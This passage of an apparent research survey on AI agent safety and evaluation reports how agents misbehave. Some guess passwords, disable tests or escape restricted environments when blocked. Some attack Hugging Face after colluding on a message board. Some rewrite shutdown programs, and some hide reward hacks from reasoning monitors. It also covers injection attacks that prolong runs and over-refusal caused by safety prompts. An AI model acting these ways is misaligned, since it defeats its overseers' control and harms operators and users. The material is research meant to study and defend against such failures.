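Technical faults can also make a task impossible. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced 12 kinds of problem into 102 software repair tasks. Six need outside help, such as a source folder that the agent can't change. Three prevent the agent from testing its work, two are temporary faults that clear after one or two failed attempts, and in the last, the reported bug is already gone. An agent that gives up at the first error will fail on the temporary faults, and one that never gives up will fail on the problems that need outside help.

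The researchers defined in advance what evidence would be enough to identify each problem. For the protected folder, the agent has enough evidence once an edit has failed and it has either checked who owns the folder or tried unsuccessfully to change the permissions. Eight models then attempted the tasks, with a limit of 80 steps.

When a fault required outside help, agents collected enough evidence in 98.6% of runs, after an average of 7.5 steps. But they then made an average of 38.9 more tool calls. In 3.9% of runs, they tried something unsafe, such as guessing passwords, reading protected credentials or disabling tests.

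Every unsafe attempt the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence. If the attempts had been spread evenly across each run, about one in six would have come earlier. Agents therefore seem to turn to unsafe methods once the ordinary ones have failed. The researchers looked for only five kinds of unsafe attempt, so they may have missed others.

They then gave agents a tool for handing the task back to a person, with instructions on when to use it. The table shows the results for faults that need outside help.

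| Measure | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that used all 80 steps | 34.0% | 6.7% |
| Average tool calls after enough evidence | 38.9 | 17.5 |
| Runs with an unsafe attempt after enough evidence | 3.89% | 0.68% |

Agents without the tool could already end a run honestly by saying they hadn't verified their work. The tool and its instructions seem to have helped by making it clear that stopping was acceptable, though the experiment can't separate the tool's effect from that of the instructions. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the most unsafe attempts, which occurred in 18.0% of its runs without the tool and about 4% with it.

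Some models hardly used the tool. Qwen3-Coder 30B handed back only 19.7% of the tasks that needed outside help, so Chen and colleagues added a monitor to its harness. When tool outputs suggested a lasting fault, the monitor reminded the model to review what it could still do. On a new set of tasks, the monitor raised the share handed back from 16.3% to 42.5%. The harness then fixed the fault whenever the model asked for help, and the share of tasks it eventually completed rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. The model's success rate on tasks without a fault barely changed. Stopping at the right time can therefore make an agent more useful as well as safer, if someone responds to its request for help.

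The person who takes over also needs to know what the agent has done. Another model rated 74.1% of the requests for help as containing enough information to act on. Nearly all the rest described the fault and the help needed but were vague about the agent's progress.

### Attacks that delay stopping

An attacker can exploit persistence by planting text in a web page or document to convince an agent that its work isn't finished. This can work because many agents decide for themselves when a task is complete. A deceived agent keeps going after it has done what the user asked, which wastes its operator's time and money even if it does nothing forbidden.

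*LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks of this kind on agents built from eight models. The attacks made the agents take 3.57 times as many steps as normal on average, and 25 times in the worst case. They were less effective on tasks with a clear endpoint, such as math problems, than on open-ended ones. Models also differed in which kinds of planted text affected them most.

Xu and colleagues don't report whether an instruction to persist makes the attacks more effective. It could, since telling an agent to continue until a task is "fully done" may let planted text define "done". The harness can limit the damage by independently checking whether the task is complete, for example by running a program's tests. It can also cap the number of steps, and a generous cap needn't interfere much with normal work. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, agents finished within 80 steps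 in 98.5% of runs that had no fault or only a temporary one.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI described as "highly-persistent".

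OpenAI's report on the incident lists persistence over long tasks as one of three contributing factors, along with impossible tasks and messages from other agents. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

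OpenAI says persistence "can amplify misalignment", which is a weaker claim than saying it caused the attack. OpenAI also found that training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for exploiting weaknesses in their environment. Longer runs may simply have given these habits more chances to appear.

METR agrees that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, but it didn't investigate how the behavior arose in training. It also found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain as persistence at their own tasks. Neither report compares models that differ only in persistence, so it's not possible to tell from the incident how much persistence contributed.

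OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) offers a clearer contrast between models. It describes an internal model built to work for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. In one case, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its restricted environment. Earlier models had given up without finding one, so the difference could reflect greater skill as well as greater persistence.

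OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember helped keep their behavior within bounds. Some persistent agents may therefore break a rule because they have forgotten it, unlike most of those in *Unfinished-Bench*. OpenAI added a monitor that examines the whole run and can pause it, because a series of steps can lead to a harmful result even if each step looks acceptable.

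### Human correction and shutdown

A persistent agent might also treat an order to stop as an obstacle. Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, argues that this can happen when an agent doesn't distinguish human intervention from ordinary setbacks. One remedy, which Chin takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is to make an agent uncertain about its goal. The agent then has a reason to accept correction, because its understanding of the goal might be wrong.

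Chin describes experiments by Palisade Research in which models worked through a series of math problems and learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs. That fell to 7 of 100 when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. The models may have resisted because they were trying to finish the problems, but they also resisted more when they learned that they would never run again.

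Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SURVAIVAL*, tried to separate these explanations. A simulated user left an agent to make a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down, give up access or hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse the change in 26.4% of runs. They cited their own fate in 37% of those runs and the task in 30%.

An agent's stated reasons can be misleading, but here each reason became less common after a different change to the scenario. When the agent faced restrictions instead of permanent deletion, cases in which it cited its own fate fell from 10% to 3% of all runs, while cases citing the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, cases citing the task fell to about 6%, while cases citing the agent's fate didn't change. Only some resistance to shutdown therefore looks like persistence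 at a task.

Some of this resistance may also be reasonable. A coding agent that had to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory contained the only copy of a free clinic's notes. A careful employee might also hesitate to delete those notes.

The test also counts handing a decision back to the user as delay if the user has already delegated it. Claude Haiku 5.5 did this in 43% of the cases where it showed self-preservation. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, handing a task back was often the right response. Training an agent to return blocked tasks could therefore make it look worse on *SURVAIVAL*, even if it never tried to keep itself running. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the user can be reasonable.

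The experiment varied the agent's situation but not its instructions to persist, so it supports a link between unfinished work and resistance to correction but can't show that making an agent more persistent makes it harder to stop.

### Capability or robustness

Much of the evidence in this section concerns a conflict between capability and safety, not between two kinds of robustness. Developers make agents persistent because it improves performance. In *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, Lee and colleagues also tested their persistence harness on ten hard optimization problems, and the share of runs with a valid solution rose from 60.0% to 78.9%. They cite an OpenAI guide in which several reminders, including one to keep going, together raised a coding score by nearly 20%. Neither result involved an attacker or a fault for the agent to overcome.

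If the difficulty of a long task counted as a threat because it can make an agent fail, almost any improvement in ability would count as robustness. To demonstrate a conflict between two threats, an experiment would have to show that making agents more persistent helps them resist false blocks or distractions but also makes them break genuine rules more often. *Unfinished-Bench* includes a version of each scenario without a rule, which could have been part of such a test, but the researchers ran it only without persistence.

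Chen and colleagues' results come closer, because their tool for handing tasks back made agents less persistent and they measured its effect on both lasting and temporary faults. One temporary fault cleared after two failed attempts. Ten agents with the tool gave up on that fault without making any repair, although their next attempt would have worked. Nine of the ten were GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on temporary faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7% with the tool, or 13 fewer repairs out of 204.

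A defense against persisting too long may have made that model worse at overcoming temporary faults, which would be negative transfer. But the effect was small and could partly be chance. Across all eight models, success on temporary faults fell by only 0.8 points on average, and three models improved. Most of the models could therefore stop sooner at real barriers without becoming much worse at overcoming temporary faults.

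Attackers can also create false blocks, such as Xiao's forged compliance warnings. However, Xiao varied caution rather than persistence. A more persistent agent might ignore genuine warnings as well as forged ones.

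## How safety dispositions affect one another

Persistence and skepticism can each lead an agent to ignore a warning that blocks its task. Whether they reinforce or oppose each other depends on the action requested in a message and whether the agent can check the message.

### A notice to stop

Suppose an agent is halfway through releasing new software when it reads "stop, approval missing" in a file. The agent should stop and report the problem if the notice is genuine, but carry on if an attacker planted it to delay the release.

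A plain agent believes the notice and usually stops. A persistent agent is more likely to look for a way to finish anyway. A skeptical agent gives the notice less weight because it can't verify it. An agent with both dispositions has a motive to continue and a reason to dismiss the notice. The table gives invented stopping rates for each agent, assuming that each disposition divides the odds of stopping by four.

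| | Ordinary skepticism | High skepticism |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary persistence | 80% | 50% |
| High persistence | 50% | 20% |

The genuine and planted notices look identical, so each agent obeys both kinds at the same rate. The plain agent obeys 80% of them, and the agent with both dispositions obeys 20%. The two dispositions therefore reinforce each other, which helps when a notice is planted and does harm when it is genuine.

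When an agent receives the message "approval granted, continue", persistence makes it more likely to act on the message, while skepticism makes it more likely to doubt it. Adding skepticism to a persistent agent therefore protects against forged permission, but it also makes the agent more likely to ignore a real prohibition.

### Checking the notice

Now suppose the company keeps a register of approvals that only the release manager can edit. Skeptical agents check it 90% of the time and the others 20%. If the register shows that the release is approved, every agent that checks ignores the notice. If it shows that the release isn't approved, then of the agents that check, those with ordinary persistence always stop, but persistent ones stop only 70% of the time. Agents that don't check behave as before.

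Let $v$ be the probability that an agent checks, $c$ the probability that it stops once the register confirms the notice, and $s$ the probability that it stops without checking. Then

$$\Pr(\text{obeys genuine notice}) = vc + (1-v)s,$$
$$\Pr(\text{resists planted notice}) = v + (1-v)(1-s).$$

The table compares the results with and without the register, in percent.

| Agent | Obeys genuine, no register | Resists planted, no register | Obeys genuine, register | Resists planted, register |
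|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 80 | 20 | 84 | 36 |
| Persistent | 50 | 50 | 54 | 60 |
| Skeptical | 50 | 50 | 95 | 95 |
| Both | 20 | 80 | 65 | 98 |

Without the register, skepticism reduces one error but increases the other. If agents can check the register, skepticism reduces both errors, because skeptical agents usually do check it. Persistence does harm even when the register is available, since some persistent agents continue after confirming that approval is missing.

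Asking the user can also settle the question, but only if the user knows whether the approval exists. A reply without that information can make the agent more likely to break the rule. In Lee and colleagues' release task, where the approval was also missing, three open models with the persistence harness broke the rule in 68.8% of runs when the user stayed silent and in 95.8% when the user expressed trust and told them to keep going.

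Persistence also affects some rules more than others. GPT-5.6 Luna did not break the release rule in any of the six conditions. But with the persistence harness and no user, it broke the rule against deleting protected records in 11 of 16 runs, compared with none under the ordinary harness.

### Ranking instructions by source

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model to resolve conflicts between instructions according to their source. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) describes training a model to put its user's instructions above text in documents and tool outputs. This helps against prompt injection because the user's request outranks anything an attacker plants in a file.

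Lee and colleagues point out that the documents in their tasks contain the legitimate safety rules, so an agent that ranks the user's instruction above the documents breaks those rules. In the release example, the user asks the agent to release the new version, but a file contains a notice to stop because approval is missing. A model that strictly follows the hierarchy will release it, which is right if the notice is planted and wrong if it is genuine. Lee and colleagues didn't compare models with and without this training, so the size of the effect is unknown.

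The hierarchy ranks text by the channel that delivers it, even though a rule's authority depends on who issued it. A company's release policy normally outranks one employee's request, but the agent may read that policy from a low-ranking file. The company could put its most important rules in the harness's standing instructions, where they would rank higher.

A developer's own guidelines can conflict too. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as fairness and business success, and gave them to 12 leading models. The models diverged sharply in more than 70,000 cases, with some favoring a value that others opposed.

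The researchers also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's published guidelines. Requests that had produced strong disagreement were 5 to 13 times as likely to lead all five models to break the guidelines. Often, assuming good intentions conflicted with following safety restrictions, and the models seemed to choose between them arbitrarily. The three models that judged compliance agreed only moderately, so some of these violations may reflect unclear wording. The study used written requests rather than agent tasks, but an agent told both to finish its work and to respect company rules could face a similar conflict.

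### The cost of wary colleagues

Agents that work together also have to decide which messages from colleagues to trust. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents. One agent received a malicious message designed to cause an explosion and could pass the message on to the others.

Two of their defenses added safety instructions to every agent's prompt. The passive version warned agents about suspicious messages, and the active version also told them to stop such messages from spreading. The other two defenses, which the researchers called vaccines, gave each agent a false memory of safely handling a different malicious message. The agent refused in the passive vaccine's memory, and in the active one it also warned its colleagues.

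In a second experiment, the researchers sent agents unusual but harmless instructions and recorded how often the agents complied. The table gives averages for five OpenAI models, in percent.

| Defense | Runs without an explosion | Harmless instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 87.1 |
| Passive instructions | 87.2 | 52.3 |
| Active instructions | 87.8 | 60.7 |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3 | 87.5 |
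| Active vaccine | 90.0 | 87.6 |

The safety instructions prevented explosions in about 11 more runs per 100, but they also made agents refuse many more harmless requests. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no explosions with the active instructions, compared with seven in 36 runs without a defense. But it followed only 16.7% of harmless instructions, down from 91.7%. The vaccines made the laboratory safer without reducing cooperation on average. The difference may arise because an example of a malicious message helps agents recognize similar ones, while a general warning makes them suspicious of anything unusual, but Peigné and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

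A genuine notice to stop is also an unusual instruction, so an agent that has become wary of unusual instructions may ignore it. The experiment included no genuine notices, so it can't show how often this would happen. The models tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, are old, and current agents may respond differently.

### Training a model to hide its shortcuts

Training against a bad behavior can also make it harder to detect. Reward hacking means getting a high score in training by exploiting a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. Developers can sometimes catch it by reading the model's written reasoning, but only if the model mentions the shortcut there.

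Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a small Google training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning too. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

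The 61% drop seems to measure how often hacking terms appeared, not how many hacks the model discussed. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Anyone who took the drop in hacking terms as a drop in hacking would have been wrong.

In a comparable run where training had no access to the model's reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions in the penalized run. This is negative transfer, because a measure against shortcuts made the system more vulnerable to undetected ones. The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also caused the increase in hacking.

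### Training good behavior in general

The opposite can happen when training rewards good behavior across many situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They wrote conversations around 15 desirable traits in 12 fields, including medicine, law and engineering. One trait is corrigibility, which includes accepting correction or shutdown. Another is pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate. "Persistently" in the title means that the good behavior survives attempts to corrupt it.

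The researchers used these conversations for 5% of a model's reinforcement learning and compared that model with one that received the same amount of ordinary training. The model with the new training did better on 44 of 53 tests and significantly worse on three, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. A model that received only health-related conversations also improved on unrelated tests. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it avoided reward hacking 40.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the ordinary model.

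The reward was essential. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the model didn't improve significantly on any of the ten tests they chose for this comparison.

Unlike the penalty in Google's run, this training didn't make bad behavior harder to detect. Jagadeesh and colleagues multiplied the share of misbehavior that a monitor caught by the share of good behavior that it cleared. This score rose from 0.740 to 0.907 on a test of scheming, where a model covertly works against its instructions, and rose slightly on two other tests.

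The trained model also became harder to steer toward bad behavior, and it did not become less responsive to good instructions. The table gives average scores (higher is better) on five health tests under three prompts.

| Prompt | Ordinary training | Beneficial-trait training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.395 | 0.455 |
| Asks for bad medical advice | 0.144 | 0.336 |
| Asks for careful medical advice | 0.483 | 0.548 |

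The bad prompt lowered the ordinary model's score by 0.251 and the trained model's by only 0.119. The careful prompt raised both scores by about 0.09. A model that ignored all prompts wouldn't show this pattern. But these prompts differ clearly in content, while a forged notice may be identical to a genuine one.

Some of the benefit came from the trained model refusing more often. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations. When neither model refused, the trained model still scored higher on 19 of 20 tests. But it scored only 0.002 higher on the test of scheming, and 0.003 lower on a test of deception in the model's reasoning. More frequent refusals may account for most of the improvement on those two tests.

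The corrigibility score rose from 0.264 to 0.468. However, the researchers scored only seven of the 15 traits directly. The seven didn't include pursuing a goal without breaking rules, the trait closest to obeying a genuine notice to stop. The study therefore shows that many kinds of good behavior can improve together, but not that a persistent agent would become better at respecting documented rules.

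In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found that teaching a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated the model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test also raised the test score but didn't improve results on separate audits. Jagadeesh and colleagues report that training on explanations of why a behavior is desirable worked better than training on examples of the behavior alone, and that some of the benefit survived further reinforcement learning.

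Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, is less optimistic, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment rather than an experiment, but it may reflect unpublished failures. It is also compatible with the positive results, since Kutasov and colleagues found that some training carried over and some didn't. Broad training can improve several behaviors at once, but developers can't assume it will improve one they haven't tested.

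### Comparing dispositions across models

If safety behaviors generally supported one another, models that did well on one safety test would tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment tests and found an average rank correlation of only 0.107 between tests. When they shuffled the scores at random, the average was almost always between −0.019 and 0.029, so the relationship is probably real but weak. Adjusting for general ability reduced the average correlation to 0.063. Even two tests of reward hacking weren't strongly correlated.

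Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, found almost no relationship between two other properties. They asked 15 models to play 100 characters and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times as each character. If $\sigma_{pq}$ is the standard deviation of a model's repeated answers as character $p$ to question $q$, its moral robustness is

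$$R = \frac{1}{\bar\sigma}, \qquad \bar\sigma = \frac{1}{|P||Q|}\sum_{p \in P}\sum_{q \in Q}\sigma_{pq},$$

where $P$ is the set of characters and $Q$ the set of questions. If $\mu_{pq}$ is the average of those answers and $\bar\mu_q$ is the average for question $q$ across all characters, its moral susceptibility is

$$S = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\tau_q, \qquad \tau_q = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}(\mu_{pq} - \bar\mu_q)^2}.$$

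A model can be both highly robust, meaning it gives nearly the same answer each time it plays a given character, and highly susceptible, meaning it gives very different answers as different characters. For example, it might always answer 5 as a priest and always answer 1 as a pirate.

Across the 15 models, the correlation between robustness and susceptibility was −0.03. With so few models, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5 is consistent with this result. The models also came from only six families, and differences between families accounted for nearly all the variation in robustness, so they provide less information than 15 unrelated models would.

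Robustness here means consistency, even if the answers are consistently bad, and susceptibility partly reflects how well a model plays the character it was asked to play, so neither measures resistance to an attack. The result is a reason not to treat "robust" and "not susceptible" as the same thing, but it provides little evidence about persistence and skepticism in agents.

Comparisons between models can't show how strengthening one disposition affects another. A careful company might train its models both to resist planted instructions and to obey genuine rules, so the two dispositions would be positively correlated across models. Further training against planted instructions could still make each model worse at obeying rules.

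### Varying persistence and skepticism together

Lee and colleagues varied persistence but not skepticism. In *TRUSTMI*, Lasnier and colleagues varied trust, and Peigné and colleagues varied wariness, but neither team varied persistence. To find out how persistence and skepticism interact, researchers need a factorial experiment, which varies both and tests every combination.

The release task could serve as a starting point. Researchers would test the same model with four prompts, padded with neutral text to the same length. One prompt would be plain, and the others would make the model persistent, skeptical or both. The agent would then find a message telling it either to stop or to continue. In some runs it could check the message against a protected register, and in others it would have no way to tell a genuine message from a planted one.

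Without the register, the genuine and planted versions are identical, so one set of runs covers both. Four agents and two messages give eight conditions. With the register, the two versions need separate runs, which adds 16 conditions. Runs with no message would show whether the prompts affect ordinary performance.

For each message, the analysis could fit the probability $p$ that the agent stops to

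$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + bP + cS + dPS,$$

where $P$ is 1 for a persistent agent and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is the same for skepticism. The coefficients $b$ and $c$ describe the effect of each disposition on its own. The interaction $d$ shows whether having both changes the odds of stopping by more or less than the two separate effects predict. In the invented example of the notice to stop, $d$ is zero, because each disposition cuts the odds to a quarter whether or not the other is present.

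Measuring an interaction takes many runs. With the stopping rates in that example, researchers would need about 335 runs for each of the four agents to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction that doubles or halves the odds. With 48 runs per model and condition, the number Lee and colleagues used, researchers could reliably detect only a roughly sixfold change in the odds. They would also need many scenarios, because repeated runs of one scenario may share its peculiarities.

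Finally, the researchers would have to check that each prompt changes only the intended disposition. They could measure persistence with temporary faults that clear after a few attempts, and skepticism with false claims that do not affect whether the agent can finish its task. If the persistence prompt also made agents doubt those claims, the two dispositions might share internal mechanisms. If it made them doubt only messages that block the task, it would be more likely that persistent agents look for reasons to dismiss obstacles.

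## Designing evaluation suites

When developers change an agent's training, prompt or harness to protect it from one threat, they need to check whether the change has made it weaker against another. A test suite can detect this only if it covers both threats.

### Comparing every defense on every threat

The basic result should be a table with a row for each version of the agent and a column for each threat. The rows should include the undefended agent, to reveal negative transfer, and agents defended against a single threat, to show how much robustness to that threat is lost when an agent is defended against all of them.

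*INFUSE* planted instructions in 40 command-line tasks and tested 19 models. It compared defenses on five of those models, using the tasks where agents were most vulnerable. Rewording outside text before the agent read it cut the average success rate of attacks by 16.3 percentage points. But it raised the rate by 2.5 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4.9 points for Qwen2.5 14B, increases that aren't visible from the average alone.

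Averaging results across threats also hides differences between them. In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents that order food, help in shops and book travel. Their attacks came through five channels: the user's request, the environment (such as product descriptions), the agent's memory, the results that tools return, and the agent's standing instructions. On the food delivery tasks, a reminder of the safety rules cut the average success rate from 20.3% to 4.6% for attacks in the user's request and from 11.1% to 4.4% for attacks in the environment. With the same reminder, attacks still succeeded in 45.3% of cases through tool results and 43.4% through the standing instructions.

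Evaluation suites should also test changes that aren't meant as defenses, such as turning on reasoning. Zheng and colleagues ran four models with and without it. Reasoning made every model more vulnerable to malicious standing instructions in all three settings, by as much as 42 percentage points. Yet it made Claude Haiku 4.5 less vulnerable to false memories, by 8 points in each setting. With 50 tasks per channel and setting, 8 points is only about four tasks, so the gain is persuasive mainly because it appeared in all three settings.

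Whether an attack succeeds can depend as much on the harness as on the model. *INFUSE* took 456 attacks that had succeeded in a simple harness and repeated them with the same models in Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, where 22.4% succeeded. The drop overstates the difference between harnesses, because some of the attacks would probably have failed on a second try in the simple harness too. Repeating them in the simple harness as well would have shown how many.

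A full table requires many runs but is feasible. With four defenses, an undefended agent and eight threats, it has 40 cells. Developers need about 350 runs per cell to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 70% to 60%, or 14,000 runs in total. *INFUSE* collected almost 42,000 attacked runs. A larger table also produces more false alarms. Even if no defense had any effect, 32 comparisons with the undefended agent would yield, on average, one or two statistically significant differences at the usual 5% level. Developers should therefore confirm any apparent harm with fresh runs before they abandon a defense.

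### Pairing tests that call for opposite responses

An agent that ignores everything it reads can pass every test of resistance, and one that never finishes anything can pass every test of stopping. Each test where the agent should resist therefore needs a matching test where it should trust, yield or stop. For users' claims, a suite can measure both whether the agent yields without good evidence and whether it updates when the evidence warrants it. For an office agent, a pair might be a forged notice to stop and a genuine one, with identical wording but different entries in a protected register.

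Scoring whole pairs exposes agents that follow a blanket rule. One that always stops gets half of the individual tests right but none of the pairs. The agent must have some way to tell the two cases apart, however. If it has none, and it stops with probability $p$ whichever notice it reads, then in separate runs it gets both right with probability

$$p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

Designers should first check that a careful person with the agent's tools could get both cases in a pair right. If not, a low score on that pair is a fault of the test.

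Current suites only partly measure the side effects of a defense. *INFUSE* runs each task with and without an attack, which shows whether a defense makes an agent less useful. A prompt telling agents to ignore outside instructions cut the success rate of attacks from 58.2% to 14.3%. The prompt raised Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's task completion rate by 42.4 percentage points and lowered Gemma 3 12B's by 16.9. But none of the scores measures whether agents with this prompt still stop when a genuine rule in a file requires it.

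If an evaluation suite doesn't measure usefulness, an agent that fails to act can appear to resist attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in *INFUSE*, at 3.2%, but the paper attributes this to a spending limit that cut its runs short. An automatic check for concrete traces of the attacks, such as altered credentials, put the rate at 11.4%. The main score in *Risky-Bench* counts only successful attacks, so an agent that did nothing would look perfectly safe.

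*Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) covers both sides more fully. Its 904 scenarios test 37 behaviors, including accepting valid corrections and standing by a sound assessment when the user claims special expertise. These two behaviors are tested in separate scenarios, though, so a model might do well on both by recognizing the type of scenario instead of weighing the evidence. AgentDyn comes closer to matched pairs because it mixes planted and legitimate instructions.

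Developers' safety reports can be one-sided in the same way. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's safety report on Gemini 4 as finding that attacks from a public contest succeeded against recent Gemini models less than 1% of the time. This figure measures only resistance to attacks. A company choosing a model would also need to know how often the model follows genuine instructions that arrive through the same channels.

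Pairing each forged notice with a genuine one at most doubles the number of tests, and often adds fewer, because several forgeries can share one genuine notice. Writing the genuine cases may be harder than running them, because attacks can be generic but a realistic approval procedure has to come from someone who knows how such procedures work.

### Averages, worst cases and joint success

The table gives invented pass rates, in percent, for two agents that attempt the same 100 tasks under each of three threats. Joint success, like union accuracy, counts only the tasks an agent passes under all three threats.

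| Agent | Planted instructions | False tool outputs | Missing approvals | Average | Worst threat | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 30 | 70 | 30 | 10 to 30 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 10 to 70 |

The averages are equal, although agent A usually fails when an approval is missing. Agent B has no such weakness, but its joint success is still uncertain. It fails 30 tasks under each threat. If these are always the same 30, it passes the other 70 under every threat. If it fails a different 30 each time, only ten tasks remain that it always passes, and agent A could have the higher joint success. In general, if the pass rates under $n$ threats are $p_1, \dots, p_n$, joint success $J$ satisfies

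$$\max\left(0,\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i - (n-1)\right) \le J \le \min_i p_i.$$

Only per-task results can narrow this range, so a suite should run the same tasks under every threat and publish the results task by task.

The same formula applies to safety and usefulness. In *INFUSE*, attacks succeeded in 26.3% of GPT-5's runs, and it completed the user's task in 94.3%. It therefore both resisted the attack and completed the task in somewhere between 68.0% and 73.7% of runs. Attacks succeeded in 41.9% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's runs, and it completed 69.3% of tasks, so it did both in somewhere between 27.4% and 58.1% of runs. Counting the runs in which a model did both would give exact figures.

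Agents also behave inconsistently from run to run, which lowers joint success even when the threats have no effect. An agent with an independent 90% chance of passing each run will pass three in a row only 73% of the time. Running each task three times with no threat shows how much of the loss comes from this inconsistency.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports results for ten CIFAR10 image classifiers from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under l-infinity noise. Their average accuracy across several kinds of attack was 12.3 points lower than their accuracy under l-infinity noise, and their accuracy under the worst kind was 23.5 points lower. The average therefore overstated worst-case accuracy by 11.2 points, though the abstract mistakenly gives this gap as 23.5 points.

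The direction of these results is plausible, since networks trained against l-infinity noise often do badly against l1 changes, but the sizes are hard to trust. The l-infinity accuracies come from the leaderboard, while the l1 accuracies come from a single attack, and a stronger attack might lower them. Talluri lists four l1 limits but publishes no table of each model's accuracy under each kind of attack, and the project's code page, *Auto-ART*, doesn't include results for the ten models either. The gap grows with the l1 limit, so the 23.5-point figure is hard to interpret without knowing which limit was used. The figure also reflects the lowest accuracy under any one kind of attack, and union accuracy could be lower still.

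Talluri's framework also calculates an overall security score, weighted 40% on ordinary accuracy, 40% on the average failure rate of attacks and 20% on mathematically guaranteed robustness. Because this score averages over attacks, it can hide the weakness that the worst-case test is meant to expose.

### Weighting threats by deployment

A single unrealistic threat can determine a worst-case score. In *Risky-Bench*, the worst score with the safety reminder would be at least 45.3%, from attacks through tool results, but the relevant figure is 4.4% if outsiders can tamper only with product descriptions. Similarly, an attacker who can rewrite an agent's standing instructions may have easier ways to do harm than deceiving the agent. Talluri describes an earlier study of 16 image classifiers in which worst-case accuracy was below that of random guessing. If every model does that badly, the worst-case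 score is little help in choosing between them.

One reply is to weight each threat by how often it occurs and how much harm a failure does. Suppose missing approvals make up a share $s$ of the threats an agent meets, the other two threats make up the rest, and a failure over an approval is $k$ times as costly as any other. Agent A from the table above then has the lower expected cost if

$$s < \frac{1}{1 + 2k}.$$

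If all failures are equally harmful, agent A is better as long as missing approvals make up less than a third of the threats. If failing to wait for an approval is five times as harmful as other failures, agent A is better only when missing approvals make up less than 9% of the threats.

These weights suit accidents better than attacks, since attackers adapt to an agent's weaknesses. For attacks, it is safer to use the worst score among the channels an attacker could realistically reach. Publishing the full table as well lets a company with different exposures apply its own weights.

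The agent's work also affects which threats matter most. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) altered the information available to ten models in two environments, *APEX-Agents* (professional tasks in banking, consulting and law) and *Toolathlon* (long tasks in ordinary software). Each change removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or made something false in the user's request, the written procedures, the context from earlier work or the tool descriptions. The study applied each of the 12 resulting kinds of change to 25 tasks per environment. An agent that lacked necessary information could still succeed by asking for it.

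The table gives scores for five of the models on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | *APEX-Agents*, original | *APEX-Agents*, altered | *Toolathlon*, original | *Toolathlon*, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 32.0 | 24.1 |
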